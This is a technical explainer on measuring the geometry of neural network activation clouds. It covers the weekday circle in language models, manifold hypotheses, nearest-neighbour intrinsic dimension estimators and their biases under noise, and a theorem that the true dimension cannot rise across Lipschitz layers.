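# Measuring the intrinsic geometry of neural network activation spaces

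## Activation spaces and the geometry of point clouds

A neural network passes an input through a sequence of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. The vector space of a layer's outputs is called its activation space, and a set of inputs produces a set of points there, called a point cloud. Researchers who study the geometry of these clouds want to know how many independent directions a cloud extends in, how far apart two points are when measured along the cloud, and how the cloud bends. Most of them work in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network represents and computes by studying its internal activations.

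### From inputs to points

In a vision model, each image gives one point per layer. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) uses this convention for a range of image classifiers. One of them, VGG-16, was given 1,440 rendered pictures of 40 objects, each from 36 viewpoints, so every layer has 1,440 points. The number of dimensions depends on the architecture, and falls from 802,816 after the first pooling stage to 4,096 near the output.

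With a language model, the researcher must also choose which tokens to include in the point cloud. The model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 points per layer. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, keep only the last token of each prompt. In the left-to-right models they study, only the last token's vector can contain information about the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. For each of five models with 4,096-dimensional layers, they use 10,000 passages of text to get 10,000 points per layer. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, instead take all 1,024 tokens of a single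 prompt as one cloud, so they compare positions within one passage rather than different passages.

### The weekday circle

The best-known shape in a language model is a circle of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and recorded the activation at the name of the day. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud spreads most. In the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the days lie in calendar order around a circle in the two leading directions at many layers, with Sunday next to Monday. The models also use the circle, because their answers shifted accordingly when the researchers moved an activation to another day's place on it and replaced everything else in the activation with an average. In early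 layers, this had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also has a weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so finding the shape does not establish that a model can compute with it.

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when seen closely enough. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) define this exactly by requiring that, around each point of a d-dimensional manifold, a smooth change of coordinates turns the nearby part of the set into a piece of flat d-dimensional space. A circle is a manifold with d = 1, since any short arc straightens into a segment. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying in the set. The ambient space is the full space containing the manifold, with one dimension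 for each coordinate of the layer. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best fits the manifold there. For a circle, it is the line touching the circle at that point.

A metric assigns a length to each small step, and the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps. In the Euclidean metric, a step v has length √(vᵀv). A general metric attaches a matrix G(x) to each point x and gives a step v from x the length √(vᵀG(x)v). The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold, while the chord distance is the length of the straight line between them through the ambient space. If the seven days of the week sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Tuesday are 0.90 apart along the circle and 0.87 apart in a straight line, while Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the circle and 1.95 apart in a straight line.

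Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B over all prompts whose correct answer was the same day of the week, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, built the same kind of curve and tested whether the model uses the stretches between the days. Apparently it does not. Mentioning a clock time shifts a day's activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shift it about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring behaves like seven discrete states in a circular arrangement.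 The circular arrangement is present in the data, but the curve-fitting added the points between the days.

### Two hypotheses about shape

The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Fefferman and colleagues attribute this structure to constraints, often physical ones. For example, pictures of one object under changing light have many pixels, but only a few properties of the scene can vary.

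Stated this loosely, the hypothesis cannot fail, because a sufficiently wiggly curve passes through any finite set of points. Fefferman and colleagues therefore consider only manifolds with limited dimension and volume and a minimum reach. The reach is the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. A curve that turns sharply or almost touches itself has a smaller reach. Under these limits, the number of samples needed to test the hypothesis depends on the intrinsic dimension, the volume, the reach and the tolerated error, but not on the ambient dimension. The number grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension.

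*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) presents evidence against the hypothesis in at least one part of language models. It statistically tests the vectors that several open models assign to tokens before any layer has processed them. The null hypothesis is that the region around each token is smooth and fairly flat, and the test frequently rejects it. The test covers only these input vectors, whereas the weekday circle appears in deeper layers, but the result is a reason not to assume that a whole cloud forms one smooth manifold.

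The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how networks encode concepts, namely as directions in activation space. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the activation of an input x as

Ψ(x) = Σ ρ_f(x) v_f(x),

where the sum runs over the few features f present in x, ρ_f(x) is the strength of each, and v_f(x) is a vector of length 1. In the standard hypothesis v_f is the same for every input, so each feature has one direction. A multidimensional version lets v_f(x) vary within a small subspace. Weekdays fit the multidimensional version, with the day deciding where v_f(x) points within a plane. Engels and colleagues accept that their circle is linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. What they deny is that the plane splits into two separate features. On a circle each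 coordinate constrains the other (if the horizontal one is near 1, the vertical one must be near 0), whereas features that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, do split.

The shape of a concept matters for interpretability tools. Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, usually moves an activation along a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues found that a straight line between two distant weekdays made the output probability jump between non-adjacent days, while a path along the fitted curve moved it through the intervening days in order. Gupta and colleagues obtained smooth transitions only when they steered at a late layer, close to the output; at layer 2 the output changed in steps. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary, also have trouble with curved shapes.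 According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), in practice they cover a manifold with many local and partly redundant features, none of which displays the shape. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a set of posts from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents such geometry as a crucial frontier for understanding and controlling AI models, though the weekday results are more mixed than this suggests.

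### Intrinsic and extrinsic geometry

Extrinsic geometry concerns how a manifold sits in its ambient space. Intrinsic geometry covers only what one could learn by measuring distances within the manifold. A shape is often curved in one sense but not in the other.

Rolling up a flat sheet of paper bends it in the surrounding space and shortens many chord distances. Distances along the paper stay the same because rolling does not stretch it. The rolled sheet is extrinsically curved but intrinsically flat, and a method that perfectly recovered distances along it would return a flat rectangle.

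A sphere is curved in both senses. On a flat surface, the points at distance r from a centre form a circle of circumference 2πr. On a sphere of radius R, with r measured along the surface, the circumference is 2πR sin(r/R). For R = r = 1, that is 5.29 instead of 6.28, and a surveyor could detect the difference without leaving the surface. This difference is also why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances.

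Language models may contain a sphere of this kind. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, prompted seven open models about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. In six of the models, a linear regression on the eight leading principal components predicted the positions of held-out objects with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at best. The regression targets are points on a sphere by construction, so a good fit alone does not prove that the cloud is spherical. Distances within the cloud are stronger evidence, because the coordinate peculiar to a flat sky chart contributed nothing to them. The signal almost vanished from the leading components for prompts about other matters, such as a star's temperature. Berdnikov and Liokumovich know of no earlier example in a language model that is both curved in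 this way and more than one-dimensional.

A smooth curve has no intrinsic curvature, however much it twists. Label each point by s, the length of curve between it and a starting point. The distance along the curve between the points s and t is then |s − t|, as on a straight line. On a closed loop, the same holds for any short stretch. Measurements within a loop of weekdays can therefore establish its length, the fact that it closes, and the spacing of the days along it, but not whether it is round, which is an extrinsic property.

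Extrinsic bending may still serve a purpose. Modell and colleagues show that the weekday loop in Mistral 7B looks like a circle in two principal components but also bends through a third. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model's count of characters as a one-dimensional curve that ripples through several dimensions, and explains the ripples as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable. The spacing of points along a curve also carries information. In GPT-2, Modell and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century in almost perfect order along a curve, with recent years further apart. Distance along the curve matched the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released.

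### The test circle

Nobody knows the true shape of a real activation cloud, so it helps to have an artificial one whose shape is known. The test circle is a set of points on a circle of radius 1 in 4,096 dimensions, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.02 in every coordinate:

x = (cos θ, sin θ, 0, …, 0) + ε.

A plot of the first two coordinates shows a crisp ring because the noise in each coordinate is only 2% of the radius. Across all 4,096 coordinates, however, the expected squared length of ε is 4,096 × 0.02² ≈ 1.64, so its typical length is about 1.28, which is longer than the circle's radius. This length varies by only about 0.014 from point to point, so practically every point lies about 1.28 from its true position.

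The noise increases the distances between points. Independent noise vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between two noisy points is roughly c² + 3.28, where c is the straight-line distance between their true positions. Two points with the same true position end up about 1.81 apart instead of 0, and two on opposite sides of the circle about 2.70 apart instead of 2. The noise also moves the points farther from the circle than its reach of 1, the distance within which a point is certain to have a unique nearest point on the circle.

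Real clouds can scatter much more than the test circle within the plane of the ring. For weekday names in web text, Gupta and colleagues measured an in-plane scatter of 0.65 ring radii, against 0.03 for the test circle, which isolates the effect of high-dimensional noise. Much of the weekday scatter arose because the preceding text shifts all seven days together, and subtracting that common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23.

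### Sample, scale and metric

A measured geometry depends on the sample, the scale and the metric, and a figure reported without them is hard to interpret. For example, Cheng and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues both shuffled the tokens of their texts, in partly the same models, and estimated the dimension of the resulting clouds. Shuffling lowered the dimension of clouds made of the last token from each text, but raised the dimension of clouds made of the tokens within a single prompt. These results are compatible because the two kinds of cloud contain different samples of points from the same layer.

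Scale is the distance at which one examines a cloud. At small scales noise hides the manifold, as Cheng and colleagues point out, and at large scales curvature can distort the estimate of its dimension. A language model with a finite vocabulary has only countably many possible prompts, so its activations form a countable set of points, which has dimension zero in the limit of ever smaller scales. That answer is useless, so researchers estimate the dimension the set appears to have at a given finite scale. For example, the average positions of the seven weekdays look like separate points from close by, a loop from further away, and a single blob from very far away.

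The choice of metric affects the measured geometry even when the sample and the scale stay fixed. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a manifold whose measured dimension drops to one when one coordinate is multiplied by a large factor, although its true dimension is unchanged. Euclidean distance treats all activation coordinates alike, whatever their effect on the network. Wurgaft and colleagues consider two alternatives. One shortens distances through regions where natural activations are dense, and the other measures a step by how much it changes the network's output. The shortest path between the activations for Monday and Thursday is a straight line under the Euclidean metric, but it should pass close to Tuesday and Wednesday under the alternatives.

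## Intrinsic dimension and how nearest neighbours estimate it

Nobody has a formula for the manifold behind an activation cloud, so an estimator of its dimension has to work from points and distances alone. The usual definition concerns how quickly a growing ball fills with points. Let μ be the probability distribution that the points come from, and let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random point lands within distance r of x. The pointwise dimension at x is

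d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0.

On a d-dimensional manifold with a smooth density, the probability that a sampled point lies within a small distance r of a given point is about c·rᵈ for some constant c. Doubling r therefore roughly doubles the probability on a curve (d = 1) and quadruples it on a surface (d = 2). The logarithm of the probability is about log c + d log r. Dividing this by log r gives d in the limit as r goes to zero, because log c stays fixed while log r goes to minus infinity.

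The convergence is slow. On a circle of radius 1 without noise, a small ball holds a share r/π of the points, so the formula gives 1.25 at r = 0.01 and still 1.08 at r = 0.000001. Practical estimators compare two radii instead, which cancels the constant. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the share, so the estimate is 1. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the estimators most common in work on neural networks all estimate the pointwise dimension. On a smooth manifold, this agrees with the older definitions of dimension, according to Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*. But it can vary within a cloud. If the cloud consists of a curve and a separate surface, the dimension is 1 at some points and 2 at others, and a single figure for the whole cloud hides this.

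### Linear dimension

Principal component analysis gives another kind of dimension. It yields the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the cloud along perpendicular directions, and one can count how many directions it takes to reach, say, 90% of the total variance. An alternative that needs no cut-off is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals n when the variance spreads evenly over n directions. Both measure the size of the flat subspace that the cloud occupies. Consider the curve

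x(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 5θ, sin 5θ).

The single number θ fixes a position on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. All ten coordinates have variance ½ and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 5² / 2.5 = 10, and a flat subspace needs all ten dimensions to contain the curve.

Noise affects the linear measures differently. For the test circle, with unlimited data, two directions have variance 0.5004 and the other 4,094 have 0.0004. The participation ratio is about 14, and reaching 90% of the variance takes 3,437 directions. The two large variances are still easy to see in the full list, because they are more than a thousand times larger than the rest.

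Principal component analysis can also estimate intrinsic dimension when applied to a small neighbourhood of each point, since the neighbourhood lies close to the tangent space. The estimate is the number of large local variances, but it is hard to decide which ones count as large. Binnie and colleagues tested eight common rules for this, at their default settings, on 5,000 points from a spiral curve in 13 dimensions. The estimates ranged from 0.7 to 6.5, while the true dimension is 1. The estimate also cannot exceed the number of neighbours used, because k neighbours span at most k directions around a point.

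### The two-neighbour estimator

TwoNN avoids both problems by using only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues derive it in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017) by assuming only that the density of points is constant out to r₂.

Imagine a ball that grows around a point until it meets the nearest neighbour. It has then swept a volume v₁ = ωr₁ᵈ, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. To reach the next neighbour it must sweep a further shell of volume v₂ = ω(r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ). At constant density, v₁ and v₂ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, just as the waiting times between random arrivals do. Their ratio is

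v₂ / v₁ = (r₂/r₁)ᵈ − 1.

The unknown density sets the scale of both volumes and drops out of the ratio. For two such exponential variables, the probability that v₂/v₁ exceeds t is 1/(1 + t). Setting t = mᵈ − 1 gives

P(r₂/r₁ ≤ m) = 1 − m⁻ᵈ.

There is a quick check on this result. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, and the inner ball of radius r₂/m makes up a fraction m⁻ᵈ of the volume. It follows that log(r₂/r₁) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The dimension is therefore one over the mean log ratio:

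d̂ = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.10, 1.25, 1.40, 1.80 and 2.60. The logarithms are 0.095, 0.223, 0.336, 0.588 and 0.956, their mean is 0.440, and the estimate is 1/0.440 = 2.27. This estimate is very rough because the relative standard error is about 1/√N, which is 45% for five independent ratios and 1% for 10,000.

Researchers use the name TwoNN for several methods based on the same distribution. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) estimates the dimension as log 2 / log(median ratio), which gives 2.06 for the five ratios above. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, compute for each one the fraction F of points whose ratio is no larger, and plot −log(1 − F) against the log ratio. In theory the plot is a straight line through the origin with slope d. They leave the largest 10% of the ratios out of the fit.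 In the five-ratio example, a line fitted to all but the largest ratio has slope 2.68.

The trimming matters when the data contain outliers. Facco and colleagues drew 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails. The fit to all the points gave a dimension of 6.05, and the trimmed fit gave 22.16. For a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges, the trimming hardly changed the estimate (14.09 against 13.91).

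### More neighbours and larger scales

TwoNN discards everything beyond the second neighbour. An older estimator, which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses the first k. If rⱼ is the distance to the j-th neighbour, the estimate at a point x is

d̂ₖ(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(rₖ/rⱼ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over j = 1, …, k − 1.

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable if points fall independently at constant density. With k = 2 it is the reciprocal of a single log ratio. Binnie and colleagues apply a small correction, replacing k − 1 with k − 2, and give the variance of the corrected estimate as d²/(k − 3). With 20 neighbours, the standard error at one point is therefore about 24% of d. More neighbours reduce the scatter, but they also enlarge the region in which the density must be constant and the manifold flat.

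The choice of average for combining the local estimates has a large effect when k is small. For the five ratios above, the ordinary mean of the local estimates is 4.14, raised by the ratio of 1.10, which gives a local estimate of 10.5. Averaging the log ratios and then inverting gives the harmonic mean of the local estimates, which is 2.27, as before. MacKay and Ghahramani recommended the harmonic mean, and Binnie and colleagues found it better for this estimator, especially in small neighbourhoods.

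In noisy data, a point's nearest neighbours may be so close that their distances reflect only the noise. Facco and colleagues deal with this by taking random subsamples, whose points lie farther apart. They tested this on 50,000 points from a flat plane, with slight Gaussian noise in 20 directions (standard deviation 0.0001 or 0.0002). Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2, but the estimate rose with sample size as the distances between neighbours shrank to the scale of the noise. They recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, with 784 pixels each, the plateau lay between 300 and 500 images, at a dimension of 13.4. The full set gave a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise.

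Gride, introduced in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), reaches larger scales without discarding any points. It replaces the first and second neighbours with more distant ones, such as the 32nd and 64th. A ball that holds twice as many points should have twice the volume, so the ratio of the two distances, r₆₄/r₃₂, should be close to 2^(1/d). At constant density, (r₃₂/r₆₄)ᵈ follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 32, and Gride's estimate is the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. Repeating the calculation for neighbours 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 8, and so on gives the dimension at a series of scales. Doimo (2022), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared Gride with TwoNN with thinning on a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud with noise in a third direction.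 Once the neighbourhoods were larger than the noise, Gride's estimates settled on the true dimension faster and varied less.

The distance to the k-th neighbour grows roughly as k^(1/d), where d is the intrinsic dimension. The 64th neighbour is therefore about eight times as far away as the nearest in two dimensions, but only 1.23 times as far in 20 dimensions and 1.09 times in 50. In a high-dimensional cloud, neither using more distant neighbours nor thinning the data changes the scale by much.

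### Why high dimensions are hard

At d = 50, the mean log ratio is 1/50 = 0.02. The second neighbour is typically only 1% or 2% further away than the nearest, so small errors in the ratio can change the estimate a lot. If the mean log ratio is too high by 0.005, the estimate falls from 50 to 40, and if it is too low by the same amount, the estimate rises to 67. At d = 2, the mean log ratio is 0.5, and the same errors change the estimate by only about 0.02.

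The assumption of constant density also fails, because neighbours in high dimensions are rarely close. With 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a ball needs a volume of 1/10,000 to contain one point on average, which requires a radius of 1.5. Every ball of that size extends beyond the cube, so enlarging it adds less of the cube's volume than the rule rᵈ predicts. The number of points inside the ball therefore grows too slowly, and the estimate comes out low. This affects most points, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball or cube lies near its boundary. In a 50-dimensional ball, 92% of the volume is within 5% of the radius from the surface.

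A sphere has no edge, but with too few points the neighbourhoods cover so much of it that the number of points in them also grows more slowly than rᵈ. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports TwoNN estimates of 5.85 for a six-dimensional sphere and 9.40 for a ten-dimensional one, both from 2,500 points without noise. TwoNN, Gride and the maximum likelihood estimator all gave estimates that were too low on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, and the error grew with the dimension. Schulte and Rügamer extended the comparison to the much higher dimensions found in modern networks, where the estimates are far too low.

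This bias is hard to correct in general because its size and even its direction depend on the manifold's shape. The rotations of four-dimensional space, written as 4 × 4 matrices, form a six-dimensional manifold in a 16-dimensional space. Binnie and colleagues found that the maximum likelihood estimate on 2,500 points from this manifold settles above 6 as the neighbourhoods grow, whereas for the six-dimensional sphere it settles below 6. A correction fitted to spheres would therefore push the estimate for rotations further above 6.

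### What noise does to the test circle

Noise usually raises dimension estimates. Strictly, the pointwise dimension of the noisy test circle is 4,096 rather than 1, because the noise spreads the points in every direction of the ambient space. For this reason, Ong and colleagues call estimating dimension from noisy data an ill-defined problem to some extent. One hopes to find a scale at which the estimate reflects the circle rather than the noise.

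The test circle has no such scale. If two points have true positions a distance c apart, the squared distance between their noisy positions is about c² + 3.28, and it fluctuates from pair to pair by about 0.07. With 10,000 points, neighbours on the circle are about 0.0006 apart, so for them c² is less than a millionth. The noise therefore determines which of several hundred candidates is the nearest neighbour. Treating the fluctuations as Gaussian gives a mean log ratio of about 0.003 and a TwoNN estimate of roughly 300. With a million points, the estimate would exceed 400. Both errors affect the estimate, since noise raises it far above 1 and the shortage of points keeps it far below 4,096.

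Using more distant neighbours helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the ball is large enough for the fluctuations to average out. The number of points inside it grows in proportion to c, but its radius is √(c² + 3.28), which hardly changes while c is small. The apparent dimension is then about (c² + 3.28)/c². At c = 1, where the ball already contains a third of the circle, this is 4.3. For larger balls, the circle's curvature raises the apparent dimension above the value this formula gives, and it stays above 3 until the ball contains nearly the whole cloud. The noisy plane of Facco and colleagues had a plateau because its noise vectors had a typical length below 0.001, compared with 1.28 for the test circle.

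Projecting the test circle onto its two leading principal components removes nearly all of this noise and leaves a ring with a scatter of about 0.03. A moderate number of points then gives an estimated dimension near 1. This requires knowing that two is the right number of components. In a real layer, keeping too few would remove genuine structure.

Estimators show the same sensitivity to noise on known manifolds of much lower dimension. Binnie and colleagues placed a six-dimensional sphere in 11 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which changed the results of some estimators considerably. They had tuned the settings on clean data, so Gride, whose settings can be adjusted to reduce the effect of noise, might do better than their tables suggest. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that a larger sample alone may not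 help, and that estimates deteriorate faster with noise when the manifold is strongly curved.

Many studies of networks treat their estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension. When the data are noisy, this holds only if the true dimension includes the directions of the noise. For example, an estimate of 300 for a noisy circle is not a lower bound on the dimension of the circle itself, which is 1.

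### Benchmarks

The standard test set consists of 24 artificial manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 70. Binnie and colleagues ran 13 families of estimators on it, with 625 to 5,000 points and 20 repetitions each. Most estimators were accurate in low dimensions but less accurate above six, where their errors were usually underestimates. TwoNN and Gride needed little tuning and few points on the easy manifolds, but no method did consistently well on the nonlinear ones. The best settings for one manifold were often poor for another, which suggests that published accuracies may not carry over to new data.

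Ong and colleagues tested a new estimator, L2N2, on the same manifolds. It uses the same ratio, r₂/r₁, but averages −log log(r₂/r₁), whose expected value is log d + 0.577. Subtracting 0.577 from the average and exponentiating gives an estimate of d. They prove that the estimate converges to the true dimension for any density that is bounded and stays above zero on a smooth manifold. The proof concerns very large samples, so for realistic ones they replace the theoretical constants with values fitted to Gaussian data of known dimension. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true dimension, with the figures for the older methods taken from the survey.

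| Estimator | 625 points | 2,500 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| TwoNN | 13.5 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Gride | 13.9 | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 22.3 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Local principal components | 32.3 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

L2N2 leads TwoNN by about one percentage point. The older methods benefited from settings chosen for this benchmark, and L2N2 benefited from constants fitted on dimensions 1 to 20, which cover nearly all of the test manifolds. The difference is clearer on spheres of up to 40 dimensions, where L2N2 recovered the true dimension and the other methods underestimated it.

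The true dimension of handwritten digit data is unknown, so Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress each image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. Reconstruction errors were about 21% higher when the layer was as wide as the TwoNN estimate than when it was as wide as the larger L2N2 estimate, and widening the layer beyond the L2N2 estimate brought no gain. They take this as strong evidence for L2N2, but an autoencoder can need more coordinates than the intrinsic dimension. For example, a closed loop has dimension 1, but any continuous encoding of it into a single number gives some distinct points the same value.

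None of these manifolds closely resembles an activation cloud. They contain no noise, and their ambient spaces have at most 96 dimensions, compared with thousands in a language model. An error of 10% on the benchmark therefore can't be used to predict the error on a layer's activations.

### Dimension from layer to layer

The best-known finding about networks is that intrinsic dimension rises over the early layers and falls towards the output. Ansuini and colleagues reported this pattern in image classifiers in 2019, using the TwoNN estimate. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues reported a similar pattern in large transformers trained on protein sequences or images. Cheng and colleagues then interpreted the high-dimensional layers in language models as a phase of abstraction.

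Schulte and Rügamer reproduced the rise in several settings. In ResNet-34, an image classifier, it appeared even when they estimated the dimension separately for each class of images, so mixing classes in one cloud does not fully explain it. They also ran 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. For each layer they averaged six Gride estimates, using pairs of neighbours from the first and second up to the 32nd and 64th. The average rose in all three models, mostly in the early layers. But Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the true pointwise dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, so there is dispute over what the rising half of the hump measures.

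In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) reports TwoNN estimates for six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The cloud for each layer contains about 1,800 vectors, one for every token in randomly chosen WikiText passages. The estimates peak at 19 to 22 between 40% and 60% of the network's depth, for example at layer 20 of 48 in the largest GPT-2 model, and fall to between 11 and 15 at the end. Mabrok calls this pattern an hourglass, but the profiles are widest in the middle, where an hourglass is narrow, so they show the familiar hump.

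The peaks are very similar, although the layers' ambient dimensions range from 768 to 2,048. The values themselves are less reliable, because TwoNN already underestimates the dimension of a ten-dimensional sphere sampled with 2,500 points, and these clouds have fewer points and apparently more dimensions. They also contain many tokens from the same passages, unlike the last-token clouds of Cheng and colleagues, so the two sets of profiles are not directly comparable. *Twins* (2026) reports one estimate in a similar range for an image encoder, about 15 dimensions for SigLIP's 768-dimensional features.

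Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels, is an exception. Doimo found that its dimension reaches a minimum in the middle of the network, where most classifiers and language models are near their maximum. At the same depth, images of the same class become each other's nearest neighbours. In a classifier, this class structure emerges near the output, where the dimension is also low. Low dimension may therefore accompany class structure wherever it forms in the network. Generative training alone cannot explain the difference, since GPT-2 also learns by predicting what comes next and its dimension peaks in the middle.

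Mabrok infers from the peak of about 20 that 20 to 30 directions should suffice for low-rank adaptation, a method that retrains a model by adding to each weight matrix a correction confined to a few directions. Mabrok moves from intrinsic to linear dimension here without saying so. The curve x(θ) has intrinsic dimension 1 but extends in ten directions, and a 20-dimensional cloud that bends can extend in hundreds. Low-rank corrections may work well for other reasons, but supporting the claim from geometry would also require measuring the layer's linear dimension.

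## Whether dimension estimates across layers measure dimension

Estimated dimension rises through the early layers of most networks, but the true dimension, which the estimators are meant to measure, cannot rise there. Schulte and Rügamer prove this from an elementary property of the layers. They conclude that the published estimates do not track the true dimension across layers, or even rank the layers correctly. The theorem is sound, but how far it applies to those estimates depends on the distances at which researchers measure dimension and on which vectors they treat as data points.

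### The monotonicity theorem

A map f is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. Such a map may stretch distances, but never by more than a factor of L. Multiplication by a weight matrix is Lipschitz, and so are the common activation functions, pooling, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to its input. One Lipschitz map followed by another is again Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of the two. Most networks consist of such parts, although attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, needs separate treatment.

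The proof compares two balls. Take a point x in one layer and its image y = f(x) in the next, and let μ and ν be the distributions of points in the two layers. Every point within distance ρ of x lands within Lρ of y, so the ball around y holds at least as much probability as the ball around x:

ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).

To get from here to the pointwise dimension, take logarithms and divide by the logarithm of the radius. For radii below 1 that logarithm is negative, so the inequality reverses:

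log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed. L therefore does not affect the limit, and the dimension at y is at most the dimension at x. This result requires some limit on stretching. A space-filling curve, which stretches very short distances by arbitrarily large factors, maps a line segment continuously onto a square and so raises the dimension from 1 to 2.

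The true dimension therefore cannot increase from one layer to the next in a Lipschitz network. Estimates with a consistent bias, such as always being half the true dimension, would not increase either. Since the published estimates do increase, their bias must change from layer to layer. This is a stronger objection than the familiar one that the estimates are too low.

Data need not lie on a single manifold. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from Brown and colleagues (2023) that images of different classes form disconnected sets with different estimated dimensions. The theorem covers this case, because the pointwise dimension depends only on a point's immediate surroundings and the proof applies to each set separately. Estimates for single classes in ResNet-34 also rose, so the conflict between the theorem and the estimates remains. Schulte and Rügamer computed these estimates from 500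 images in each of the seven largest categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Other convolutional networks gave similar results.

### Vanishing distances and sample distances

The theorem concerns the limit as distances shrink to zero, but estimators use the distances between neighbouring sample points. At those distances, a simple linear map can raise the apparent dimension.

For 1,000 random points in a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.00001, TwoNN gives an estimate near 1. Neighbours lie about 0.001 apart along the strip, a hundred times its width, so the distances between them depend almost entirely on their positions along its length. If a layer multiplies the width by 100,000, the strip becomes a square and the same points give an estimate near 2, although the true dimension is 2 both before and after. Detecting the second dimension in the original strip would require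 far more than 100,000 points, because only then would neighbours lie closer together than the width.

The estimate can also rise without stretching. A layer that keeps the width and divides the length by 100,000 produces a tiny square, and the estimate again goes from 1 to 2, although no distance has grown and L is 1. The inequality in the proof sets a lower bound on the probability in a ball, but at finite distances it does not constrain how fast that probability grows between two radii, which is what the estimators measure.

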